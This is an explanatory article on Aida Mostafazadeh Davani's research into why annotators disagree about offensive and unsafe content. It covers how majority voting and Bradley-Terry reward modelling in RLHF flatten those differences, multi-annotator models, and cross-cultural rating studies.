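# Aida Mostafazadeh Davani on annotator disagreement and AI alignment

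## Davani's argument and how human judgments become labels and rewards

Aida Mostafazadeh Davani is a research scientist at Google Research who studies why people disagree when they judge whether a text or an image is offensive, hateful or unsafe. She earned her doctorate at the University of Southern California, where, according to her Underline biography, she studied how cognitive biases and stereotypes enter language classifiers. She defended her thesis in April 2022 and joined Google's Responsible AI team that August, according to her website.

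Companies that build AI systems rely on people called annotators to answer questions such as whether a comment is hateful, whether a chatbot's reply is safe, or which of two answers is better. Developers use these judgments to train and test their systems. Davani argues that annotators' disagreements on such questions often reflect different values and cultures. A developer who keeps only the most common answer therefore throws out real differences of opinion along with the mistakes.

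Her fullest public statement of the argument is *Building AI for the pluralistic society* (Davani and Prabhakaran, 2025), a Google Research post of 13 February 2025. She and Prabhakaran note that human feedback is used to train AI models, steer them towards safe behaviour and assess them, and then ask "which humans are we actually talking about?" They worry that because judgments often differ along social and demographic lines, data that capture one group's views better than another's can produce a system that works less well for the second group.

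Davani and Prabhakaran set three aims in the post. The first is to find systematic differences in judgment between social groups, for which they cite datasets with deliberately varied annotators, including one with annotators from 21 countries. The second is to explain those differences using psychological research on moral values. The third is to build the meaningful differences into models, for instance with a multi-annotator model, which predicts each annotator's label separately. Their running example is offensive language. They say the ideas extend to any subjective task, which is plausible, though most of the results they cite concern offensive or unsafe language.

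Davani and Prabhakaran write that global society is pluralistic, but they call whether AI should always adapt to local values "a more nuanced question" and leave it open. They suggest that universal human rights may sometimes serve as a baseline. That suggestion goes back to a 2022 paper by Prabhakaran, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Iason Gabriel. Davani was not an author of that paper, but she has published a similar caution. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) warn that defining harm by a culture's values can conflict with fairness to marginalised groups inside that culture. A system that bases its definition of offence on each country's majority view still relies on a majority vote, taken within each country instead of across the world.

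Davani and Prabhakaran say they want AI that is controllable, extensible and transparent. In a controllable system, someone can decide when, where and how it adopts particular values. An extensible system can take in new perspectives as it reaches new cultures or as a society changes. A transparent one lets people tell which values guide a given version. These conditions apply to how a developer chooses and revises values, but they do not settle which values to choose or who should have that control.

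### From several judgments to one label

Annotation starts with items, such as social media posts, and a question with a fixed set of answers. Several annotators judge each item, because any one of them may misread it or click carelessly. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) list the usual ways of combining their answers into one: majority vote, averaging, or adjudication by an expert. The result becomes the ground truth, the label that developers treat as correct when they train or score a model. If the question is about harm, this label is a safety label. Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021) call the process flattening in a companion paper, *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*.

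In her modelling work, Davani used the Gab Hate Corpus, a collection of posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators made 86,529 judgments on 27,665 posts, roughly three per post. A majority vote reduces these judgments to 27,665 labels, one per post, so a post that two of three annotators called hateful gets the same label as a post that all three called hateful.

Averaging loses information in a different way. On a five-point scale of harm, the ratings 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 and the ratings 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 both average 2.6, though the first group is split and the second more or less agrees. This matters for safety testing as well as training. In *Whose View of Safety?*, a study of AI-generated images that Davani co-wrote, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) write that real safety evaluations often have only three to five ratings per item, which evaluators average into a single verdict of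 safe or unsafe.

Voting became standard for a good reason. If a question has a right answer and each of three annotators independently finds it nine times in ten, the majority will be right 97% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972). For marking the verbs in a sentence, hiring extra annotators and taking a vote is a cheap and sensible way to improve accuracy.

The gain depends on a right answer existing and on the errors being unrelated. Davani and colleagues argue that hate speech and similar tasks often have no single right answer, and that disagreements can be systematic, with people of similar experience departing from the majority on the same kinds of item. Voting then reduces the minority view's share of the labels instead of reducing error. If 30% of the available annotators hold such a view, it will win a vote of three about 22% of the time and a vote of eleven about 8% of the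 time. Hiring more annotators, the usual remedy for unreliable labels, therefore makes the view rarer in the final data.

### From comparisons to a reward

Chatbots need a further step because "be helpful and do no harm" has no fixed answers. The established method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between its outputs and fit a second model, the reward model, to those preferences. Last, they score the language model's responses with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Annotators mostly compare answers because people find it much easier to pick the better of two than to write a good one.

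OpenAI's InstructGPT project is an early and influential example of the second step. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, yielding six to 36 pairs to compare. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. To save money, though, only one person labelled most of the comparisons, so there was usually no second opinion that might have differed and no vote to take.

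To turn such choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. Write r_x for the score, or reward, of response x. Then

P(x preferred to y) = σ(r_x − r_y), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ converts any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a reward gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Only the gap matters, so adding five points to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged. Solving the formula for the gap gives the log odds of the preference, ln(P / (1 − P)).

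The developer fits the reward model by finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison has a penalty, −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), and the developer adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. If a share q of the judgments on a pair favours x, and x's reward exceeds the other option's by d, the average penalty for that pair is −q ln σ(d) − (1 − q) ln σ(−d). Its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − q, so the penalty is smallest where σ(d) = q. The best-fitting gap is therefore the log odds of the pooled preference, regardless of who made which judgment.

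### Two groups and one reward

In a made-up example, which does not come from Davani's work, the judgments come from two groups. Group A prefers response x to response y with probability 0.9, while Group B prefers x with probability only 0.2.

| Pool of annotators | What the dataset records | Preference for x | Reward gap, r_x − r_y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | every judgment | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| B alone | every judgment | 0.20 | −1.39 |
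| 70% A, 30% B | every judgment | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 70% A, 30% B | majority of three | 0.77 | 1.22 |
| 40% A, 60% B | every judgment | 0.48 | −0.08 |

With 70% of the annotators in group A, the pooled preference for x is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, and the reward gap is ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.80 in favour of x. A pool in which every annotator preferred x with probability 0.69 would produce the same gap, so nobody could tell a mild shared preference from a sharp division between two groups using these comparisons alone.

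If the developer draws three annotators at random for each comparison and keeps only their majority answer, the preference for x rises to 0.77 (0.69³ + 3 × 0.69² × 0.31) and the gap to 1.22, even though no annotator has changed their mind. Taking the majority raised accuracy from 90% to 97% in the case with a right answer, but here it makes the annotators look more united than they are.

The last row changes only the recruitment. If group A supplies 40% of the annotators, the pooled preference for x falls to 0.48, and y now gets the slightly higher reward. The ranking flips when A's share drops below three sevenths, about 43%. Which response the system learns to favour can thus depend on whom the contractor happened to hire, which is a simple numerical example of the post's question about "which humans".

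Optimisation can then widen a modest gap in reward. Ouyang and colleagues trained their model to increase its reward, minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point, scaled by a coefficient β. At the exact optimum, the odds of producing x over y are the starting odds multiplied by e^(gap/β). With β at 0.1, again a number chosen for illustration, a gap of 0.80 multiplies the odds by about 3,000. Real training only approximates the optimum, but a 69 to 31 split among annotators can still become more lopsided in what users see.

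The gap reflects how often annotators choose x, not how strongly they feel about it. Some developers ask how much better one response is, but Lambert reports that they most commonly reduce the answer to "chosen" and "rejected". Meta included strength of preference in the reward training for Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. If group B strongly disliked x and group A only slightly liked it, the usual method would not record that difference.

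People who work on reward models have known about this problem for some time. Ouyang and colleagues titled a section of their paper "Who are we aligning to?" and conceded that where annotators disagree, "aligning to the average labeler preference may not be desirable". They suggested that one might give more weight to annotators from a minority group when the text mainly affects that group. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on differing labels in language-model training, cites evidence that with aggregated preference labels, a model gets the same reward for decisive choices whether or not annotators agreed.

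The example assumes that the split reflects two settled outlooks, which may not be true of real data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted the disagreements in human preference datasets by cause and found that most came from factors such as underspecified tasks or response style. They too reject the usual assumption that disagreement is simple noise. But annotators who disagree about how long an answer should be are not obviously divided by culture or morals, and a developer might reasonably treat that split differently from one over what counts as an insult.

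### How Davani's experiments relate to RLHF

Davani discusses RLHF as one use of the human judgments she studies. She and her colleagues write that safety guardrails for conversational AI rest on human assessments of language, which developers get models to emulate through reinforcement learning or supervised training. They add that large language models depend on fine-tuning with annotations and feedback that are inherently shaped by cultural and moral views. According to the abstract on Google Research's *Aida Davani* page, AI safety protocols "embed" the moral values of their annotators.

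Her own experiments cover annotators, datasets, measures of agreement, and classifiers that label text. They do not include fitting a reward model to divided annotators and checking how a chatbot behaves afterwards, so extending her findings to trained chatbots is an inference. The arithmetic above makes that inference reasonable, but the size of the effect in practice depends on things outsiders cannot see. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and in the September 2026 version of his book Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI-generated preference data in the latest models is unknown, although leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. He lists whether to treat annotator disagreement as noise or as signal among the field's open questions.

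The study of AI-generated images comes closest to connecting annotator disagreement with AI alignment. Rastogi and colleagues advocate pluralistic alignment, the proposal that AI systems should reflect, or be steerable towards, differing human values. They ran a small test of steering that changed a language model's prompt but not its training. The prompt told the model to rate the harmfulness of images as a member of a given demographic group would. Without that instruction, the model's ratings had almost no correlation with those of the human annotators (about 0.02, where 1 would mean the same ranking). With it, the correlation rose to about 0.23, which Rastogi and colleagues call low.

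## What majority voting removes, and models that keep each annotator's judgment

Majority voting removes a point of view from a dataset only if the same annotators are repeatedly outvoted. Prabhakaran and colleagues looked for such annotators in three datasets that preserved every individual judgment: the Gab Hate Corpus, a set of texts that 1,481 people rated for sentiment, and GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that 82 people labelled for emotion. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how closely each annotator agreed with the majority-vote labels on the items that person had judged. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level of agreement expected by chance.

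For some emotions, such as joy, the majority label matched most annotators about equally well. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had agreement (kappa) below 0.3 with the majority label. In the sentiment data, more than 450 annotators, around a third, had very low agreement with it. These scores probably overstate agreement, because each annotator's own label counted towards the majority.

Carelessness can also produce a low score, so Prabhakaran and colleagues compared social groups in the sentiment data, which recorded the annotators' backgrounds. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. The racial gap is small compared with the spread within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26), and each person had labelled only about 40 texts.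 The result suggests only that, in this dataset, the majority label represented Black annotators slightly less well on average.

Even this check is impossible with most published datasets, because their creators release only the final labels. Some release percentages, which show that annotators disagreed on an item but not whether the same people keep dissenting. The pooled reward in the example of groups A and B also left out this information. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore urge dataset developers to release each annotator's labels anonymously, to include annotators' social backgrounds where they responsibly can, and to document how they recruited annotators and assigned items to them.

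### What a vote costs a classifier

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani and colleagues describe three problems with taking a majority vote before training. One is that the vote discards minority views. They cite a study of gang-related tweets in which annotators from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and judged the tweets differently from graduate students. Annotators with that experience are rare on general crowdsourcing sites.

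Voting can also make the labels inconsistent. Suppose two different groups of annotators label two posts that contain the same phrase. If most of one group find the phrase offensive and most of the other do not, the classifier has to learn from the same phrase with opposite labels.

Majority voting also loses each annotator's consistency. One person may always call a certain insult hateful, while another never does. Each person's labels are easy to predict, but the majority vote isn't, because it depends on which of them happened to see the post.

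### A model with one output per annotator

The remedy in the paper is to train on the individual judgments and postpone the vote. The model starts with BERT, a pretrained language model that turns a post into a list of 768 numbers. Each annotator has a small classifier, or head, on top of BERT, so the Gab model has 18 heads. Each head uses the same 768 numbers to predict whether its annotator would call the post hateful.

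Only about three of the 18 annotators labelled any given post. The training loss for post i is therefore a sum over the labels that exist:

L_i = Σ ℓ(ŷ_ij, y_ij), over the annotators j who labelled post i.

Here y_ij is annotator j's label, ŷ_ij is that head's prediction, and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch. Heads with no label for the post add no penalty. Each penalty adjusts both the head and the shared encoder, so an annotator's head also benefits from posts that only other people labelled. For a new post, all 18 heads make a prediction, and the majority vote becomes the post's label.

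Davani and colleagues compared this "multi-task" model with three others: a baseline BERT classifier trained on majority-vote labels; an ensemble of 18 BERT classifiers, one per annotator; and a multi-label model that used a single layer with 18 outputs. In the table, precision is the share of flagged posts that the majority called hateful, recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flagged, and F1 combines the two.

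| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 on the majority label | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49.53 | 68.78 | 57.32 | 20.5 |
| Ensemble | 63.98 | 46.09 | 53.54 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 66.02 | 50.16 | 56.94 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task | 59.03 | 59.98 | 59.49 | 22.3 |

The multi-task model had the best F1 and took less than two minutes longer to train than the baseline. The ensemble took nearly eight times as long and did worse, presumably because each of its classifiers was trained on only one person's labels.

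The multi-task model's advantage depends on what a moderator wants. It raised fewer false alarms than the baseline, but it caught about 60 of every 100 posts that the majority called hateful, while the baseline caught 69. The two models disagreed on 1,945 posts. In 58% of these, the baseline wrongly flagged a harmless post, often one containing a slur or the name of a social group. In another 22%, the multi-task model missed hateful posts that the baseline caught, including "It's OK to be a Nazi!!", which every annotator had called hateful.

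The multi-task model's 2.17-point lead over the baseline also calls for caution. The multi-label and multi-task designs are nearly the same mathematically, since either can represent any set of predictions that the other can. Their scores still differ by 2.55 points, probably because of details of training, and that gap is larger than the multi-task model's lead. It is safer to conclude that keeping the annotators separate did not hurt performance on this dataset.

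### Using the heads to measure uncertainty

Separate heads also provide a measure of how divided the annotators are likely to be. Davani and colleagues use the variance of the yes and no votes:

disagreement = (yes votes × no votes) / (total votes)².

A unanimous verdict gives 0, a two-to-one split gives 2 × 1 / 9 = 0.22, and an even split gives the maximum of 0.25. When they applied the formula to the heads' predictions, the average was 0.049 where the model matched the majority label and 0.170 where it did not. With 18 heads, those averages correspond to roughly one and four heads, respectively, disagreeing with the rest.

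A platform could use this score to send doubtful posts to a human moderator. It would help most with posts that the model labels harmless, where the score averaged 0.040 when the label was right and 0.141 when it was wrong. The gap was smaller for posts labeled hateful, with averages of 0.140 when the label was right and 0.199 when it was wrong.

The score followed the annotators' disagreement more closely than two standard measures of a classifier's confidence. But Davani and colleagues also trained a model to predict the amount of disagreement directly, and it did about as well. A developer who only wants to find contested posts may not need a head for each annotator, but the heads are useful when it matters who disagrees.

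### The claim of "same or better" performance

According to the paper's abstract, the approach gives "same or better performance" compared with training on combined labels across seven tasks. The tasks are detecting hate speech on Gab and six emotions in GoEmotions, where the evidence is weaker. Davani and colleagues ran the GoEmotions comparison once with all 82 annotators and once with the 53 who had more than 1,000 labels each. The figures are F1 scores on the majority label.

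| Emotion | Baseline, all 82 | Multi-task, all 82 | Baseline, 53 | Multi-task, 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 40.38 | 39.01 | 41.95 | 42.75 |
| Disgust | 38.79 | 38.31 | 37.72 | 35.77 |
| Fear | 58.96 | 54.97 | 57.68 | 58.58 |
| Joy | 47.80 | 49.53 | 47.45 | 46.26 |
| Sadness | 49.22 | 50.36 | 47.55 | 48.00 |
| Surprise | 40.96 | 38.97 | 39.44 | 40.22 |

On the full data, the multi-task model scored lower on four of the six emotions, though the ranges over repeated runs largely overlapped. Davani and colleagues traced the lower scores to annotators with few labels. Six annotators had fewer than 100 labels each, and the emotions are rare (annotators marked fear in only 1.6% of cases on average), so some heads had no positive examples to learn from.

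With the 53 busiest annotators, the multi-task model scored higher on four of the six emotions, but the two models tied at 45.3 when averaged over all six. Its overall performance was therefore the same, not better. The fix also conflicts with the model's purpose of keeping everyone's judgment, because it drops 29 people.

### Annotators with few labels

Large crowdsourced datasets make this problem worse, because they can have thousands of annotators who each label a few items. Davani and colleagues suggested grouping annotators who tend to agree and giving each group one head. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Beyond Majority Voting*. They calculated how often each pair of annotators agreed on items both had labelled, sorted the annotators into clusters (usually three), took a majority vote within each cluster, and trained a model to predict the clusters'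 labels.

Their study covers 40 datasets in 18 languages, but clustering makes sense only where the pool of annotators is larger than the number who label each item. They therefore compared clusters with individuals on only 15 datasets. With the multi-task design, clusters scored higher than individual heads on 11 of the 15 and higher than the majority-vote baseline on all 15.

The baseline seems not to have learned the task on three of the datasets, which would make the comparison with it too generous. It scored 23.5 on sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin, about what a classifier would get by labeling every post negative. It scored 26.5 on Mozambican Portuguese, the same as labeling every post neutral, and 47.4 on Gab, roughly the same as labeling no post hateful. The comparison between clusters and individual heads is therefore more informative.

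A model can also be given each annotator's background instead of their identity. *When the Majority is Wrong*, a 2023 paper, tested both approaches for predicting the ratings of individual annotators, who had each labelled only about 20 examples. Predicting from the text alone gave an average error of 0.87. Adding the annotator's identity did not help (0.88), but adding demographic information reduced the error to 0.77.

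*Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) goes further with DiADEM, a model that learns how much weight to give each demographic attribute. Its training penalises errors in predicting how divided the annotators were on an item, as well as errors in predicting their labels. On DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, its predicted disagreement correlated at 0.75 with the real disagreement. Race and age received the most weight on both DICES and a dataset about political offence. A large weight shows that an attribute helped with prediction, but doesn't establish that it caused the judgment.

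Demographic information is also a crude substitute for a person's own record. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) reports that it helps mainly with ambiguous text and with groups that are well represented in the training data. A language model prompted to reason from an annotator's profile can fall back on stereotypes. In one example from *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026), the model's reasoning relies on the assumption that women are more sensitive to some kinds of offence.

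### Perspectivism and the final decision

Davani's model is part of a wider movement in language technology called perspectivism, which holds that researchers should keep and model differing labels because several can be valid. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) called for a move toward this approach in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. Davani takes the same view of subjective tasks.

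She and her co-authors are less definite about how to turn the separate predictions into one decision. A researcher can report the whole spread of opinion, but a platform has to remove a post or leave it up. *Dealing with Disagreements* leaves that step to the application. The paper's own experiments take the majority of the heads' predictions, so a minority view is still overruled, but after prediction instead of before training. A developer could choose another rule, such as removing a post if a third of the heads predict that their annotator would object, or could adjust the predictions to different value systems.

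Some of the options Davani and colleagues mention partly conflict with their argument. One is MACE, which estimates how trustworthy each annotator is and makes most sense if there is a correct answer. Another is to use only the best-performing heads when data are scarce. But they warn in their ethical discussion that reweighting heads to predict the majority better could marginalise dissenters more than ordinary voting does. Choosing the best heads carries the same risk if performance means matching the majority.

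Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on annotation. They argue that statistical methods often mistake cultural differences for random error. They also point out that annotators can lose pay if they depart from what the client expects, so some hide their own opinion. If so, even a complete set of individual labels understates the disagreement, and no model trained on those labels can recover what is missing.

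### Mistakes, unclear rules and prejudice

The main objection to keeping every judgment is that some are not worth keeping. An annotator may have misread the post, misunderstood the instructions, or been prejudiced against the people the post mentions.

Davani's research supports this objection. For *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (2023), Davani, Atari and colleagues asked American adults to rate typical members of eight social groups, including women, Muslims and communists, on traits such as friendliness and intelligence. The same people then labelled 56 contested Gab posts, seven about each group. Of the 1,228 recruits, 371 failed checks on whether they understood the definition of hate speech, which gives some idea of how common plain error can be.

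Among the other 857 annotators, each extra point they gave a group on an eight-point intelligence scale went with 3% more hate labels on posts about that group, or about 23% more from one end of the scale to the other. Annotators were also more likely to disagree with others about posts on groups they rated as less intelligent. Their ratings of a group's warmth made no significant difference. These are associations, but they suggest that people are less likely to recognise hatred of groups they look down on.

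A majority vote does not remove such prejudice. In a 2021 preprint of the study, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues trained a classifier on majority-vote labels for posts from Gab. The classifier made more errors, both false alarms and missed hate speech, on posts about groups whose names are less closely associated with words for warmth and competence in ordinary English text.

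The preprint recommends more varied teams of annotators and models that represent their biases instead of discarding them. A separate head for each annotator would at least let a developer find one who rarely objects to attacks on one group. But that head would also reproduce the annotator's prejudice, and someone would still have to decide whether to count its predictions. The annotator's consistency wouldn't settle this, because a prejudiced annotator can be as consistent as a principled one.

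Developers need to know why annotators disagreed to respond sensibly. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes: mistakes in carrying out the task, ambiguous rules, and differing values. Developers should address mistakes with better training and quality control, and ambiguous rules by rewriting them. When values differ, they need to decide whose views to include.

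Their method learns a short set of rules from each person's safety labels, such as "unsafe if the chatbot does this and the user does that", and compares them with rules learned from experts' labels. They checked it on language models acting as annotators before applying it to people. On 350 DICES conversations, each with 123 human annotators, they found examples of all three causes:

- Some annotators called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. This was a mistake.
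- Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The instructions did not settle whether that was good enough.
- In one conversation a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot answered kindly before asking about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it.

The last two cases look similar, and it is not obvious why one concerns the rules and the other concerns values. Oesterling and colleagues accept that the boundary is often blurry, because clarifying a rule usually means choosing between values. The mistake is easier to identify, but it counts as a mistake only because the instructions said what to judge.

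### Labelling by rule or by personal belief

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive labelling, in which annotators give their own beliefs, from prescriptive labelling, in which they apply a belief written into guidelines. A researcher studying opinions about hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones. A safety evaluation that teaches annotators the company's rules also needs prescriptive labels.

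Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. One group gave personal opinions, one followed detailed guidelines, and one received only a short definition. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
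| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed rules removed most of the disagreement. This shows only that the annotators could set their opinions aside when told how to decide; they may still have disagreed about what is hateful. The short definition did not have this effect, so defining terms is not enough to make a dataset prescriptive.

The distinction limits Davani's criticism of voting to cases where labels are supposed to record annotators' beliefs, a purpose that a majority vote defeats. When annotators are supposed to apply a rule, disagreement means that somebody misapplied it or that the rule is unclear, and a vote is a reasonable way to reduce the errors. Whoever writes the guidelines then chooses the values. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in this, because people can read a written rule and challenge it, but they warn that the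 rule may ignore minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in writing it.

The Gab Hate Corpus, on which Davani built her main results, is hard to classify as prescriptive or opinion-based. Its annotators were research assistants trained in person with a manual, which sounds prescriptive. But the 2021 preprint gives their Fleiss' kappa as 0.23, close to that of Röttger's personal-opinion group. The comparison is rough, since kappa tends to be low when one label is rare, and an adjusted measure gives 0.67. Still, some differences between the 18 heads may reflect values, and others may reflect different readings of the manual. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each item, which would help researchers tell the two apart.

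## How culture, demographic group and moral values shape judgments

In her largest study, Davani measured annotators' moral values. Without such data, researchers can't tell whether annotators disagree because of their values. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) describes the study's dataset, in which 4,309 people in 21 countries rated how offensive they found online comments, then answered a questionnaire about their moral views. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* contains the main analysis of those answers.

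### The D3CODE experiment

Davani and colleagues grouped the countries into eight regions, including Latin America, Arab Culture (Egypt, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates), Oceania, and the Sinosphere (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). They recruited at least 500 people in each region and limited how far each sample could skew towards one gender or towards young people.

The 4,554 comments came from two public datasets by Jigsaw, a Google unit, whose annotators had already scored them for toxicity. Half were likely to divide people, mostly with toxicity scores near the middle of the range. Another 40% mentioned a group defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the last 10% expressed a moral sentiment. This selection makes the dataset good for studying how people differ, but it exaggerates how often they would differ over ordinary comments.

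Each annotator rated 40 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Five were harmless comments included as checks, such as "Ditto to everything said here", and the researchers removed anyone who found one of them offensive. At least three people from every region rated each comment. Half the annotators saw a definition of extremely offensive language, which described profanity and rude or hurtful words meant to insult a person or group, while the other half relied on their own understanding.

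The questionnaire came last. It has 36 statements, such as "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard", and scores each person from 1 to 5 on each of six "moral foundations". These are Care (avoiding harm to others), Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), Equality, Proportionality (reward according to merit), Loyalty and Authority.

### Differences between regions

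With the lowest rating counted as zero, average ratings ranged from 0.80 in the Sinosphere and Oceania to 1.13 in Latin America and 1.19 in Arab Culture. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The exceptions were Western Europe and North America; Sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian Cultural Sphere; and the Sinosphere and Oceania. Age, gender and social status did not explain the differences.

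The definition narrowed the gaps between regions but did not close them. The F statistic, which compares variation between regions with the remaining variation, was 18.95 among annotators without a definition and 15.22 among those with one. This fits what Röttger and colleagues found with hate speech, where a short definition did little to increase agreement but detailed guidelines increased it greatly. More detailed guidelines might have narrowed the regional gaps further, but the study did not test them.

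With about 150,000 ratings, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The largest gap between regions was 0.39 points, while ratings within a single region had a standard deviation of 1.19 to 1.48. Averages also don't show which comments people object to. One comment blamed feminism for transgender athletes. A majority found it offensive in Arab Culture, Latin America, North America and Oceania, but not in the other four regions. Oceania and the Sinosphere differed on this comment even though they have the same average rating.

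The 176 Chinese annotators gave an average rating below 0.6, far lower than any other country's. Davani and colleagues could not tell whether the low average reflected Chinese norms or the particular people they had recruited, two thirds of whom were aged 30 to 50. The regional differences remained when they left China out. Annotators in countries culturally closer to the United States tended to give lower ratings, but this association was significant only without China (p = 0.005, against 0.18 with it).

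Every comment was in English, and all annotators said they read and wrote it well. Fluent English speakers in Vietnam or Egypt may not be typical of their countries, and the comments contain little about local politics or local insults. Annotators could answer that they did not understand a comment. Those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and Sub-Saharan Africa. The higher rate may reflect a greater willingness to admit confusion, since annotators in countries like Canada seem unlikely to have found the English harder. If so, some ratings from the regions with lower rates are guesses.

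Davani and colleagues also compared each region's majority vote with the scores of Perspective API, a commercial tool for detecting toxic comments. The scores matched the votes from Latin America and Arab Culture best, and those from Oceania and the Sinosphere worst. The low match with North America concerned the researchers because they assumed that North American websites were the main users of the tool's English model. They suggest that the tool's training labels may have come largely from crowdworkers in the Global South.

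### From countries to individual values

Davani and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from each source. Country accounted for 2.9% and region for 0.7%, while differences between individuals accounted for 39.5%. The remaining 57% or so includes differences between the comments and unexplained variation.

These figures are the main reason Davani looks beyond demographic categories. If nationality is such a weak predictor of how a person will rate a comment, a developer who recruits ten people from each of ten countries may still miss some of the range of opinion. In the study's preprint, Davani and colleagues suggest that aligning AI with the moral foundations people care about may be more effective and efficient than focusing mainly on demographics.

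They offer two pieces of evidence for this. One is a mediation analysis, which asks whether part of the link between region and ratings runs through something else, in this case moral values. Regions differed on all six foundations, but only Care and Purity carried a significant part of the regional difference in ratings. The other compares people with their compatriots. It splits each annotator's Care score into the national average and a personal deviation:

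Care of annotator i = average Care in i's country + i's deviation from that average.

Each additional point of personal deviation was associated with a rating 0.14 points higher. For Purity, the rating was 0.05 points higher. Both associations were statistically significant, but those with the national averages were not.

Davani and colleagues conclude in their abstract that moral values play "a far more important role" than geography and culture, but their numbers do not support so strong a claim. The 39.5% covers everything that makes one person's ratings consistently higher than another's, not moral values alone. That could include politics, experience of abuse, or a habit of picking high numbers.

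By a rough calculation, Care would explain at most about 1.4% of the variance in the ratings. That is half of what country explains, and less than 4% of the differences between individuals. The calculation assumes that Care scores have a standard deviation of a full point within countries, which is generous on a five-point scale where most people score high. Care would then add 0.14² ≈ 0.02 to the variance of the ratings, which is at least 1.4 in total (1.19², from the region with the least spread). Two people from the same country would have to differ by 2.8 points on Care to match the gap between Arab Culture and the Sinosphere.

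It is unclear from the data whether national values matter less than personal ones. The coefficient for a country's average Care was 0.27, nearly twice the coefficient for individual Care, but with only 21 countries the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant (p = 0.087).

Some of the association between moral values and offensiveness ratings could come from how people answer surveys. Someone who tends to choose high numbers will score high on Care and also rate comments as more offensive. When Davani and colleagues sorted annotators into six clusters by moral profile, one cluster agreed strongly with every foundation. Most of its members came from the Indian Cultural Sphere, Sub-Saharan Africa and Arab Culture, all regions with fairly high offensiveness ratings. But if this habit were the whole explanation, all six foundations should have shown the mediating effect, and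 only two did. Moral values probably influence what people find offensive, but the questionnaire captures only a small part of why they disagree.

### Measuring whether a group shares a view

A group's average cannot show whether its members agree with each other. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, a paper Davani co-wrote, propose a way to measure this. They calculate how much the members of a group agree among themselves and how much they agree with everyone else. Dividing the first by the second gives the Group Association Index:

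GAI = in-group agreement / cross-group agreement.

A GAI above 1 means that a group's members agree with each other more than with outsiders. A GAI below 1 means that they agree more with outsiders, so the group's name does not describe a common outlook. The ratio is useful because low agreement within a group may only mean that the task is hard for everyone.

The main measure of in-group agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. The cross-group measure works the same way but pairs each member with people outside the group.

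Ordinary significance tests assume independent data points, but hundreds of ratings from the same person are not independent. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore use a permutation test. They keep the ratings fixed and shuffle the demographic profiles among the annotators, so that "White men" becomes a random group with the same number of people. They recalculate the index, repeat this many times, and count how often the shuffled data give a value as extreme as the real one.

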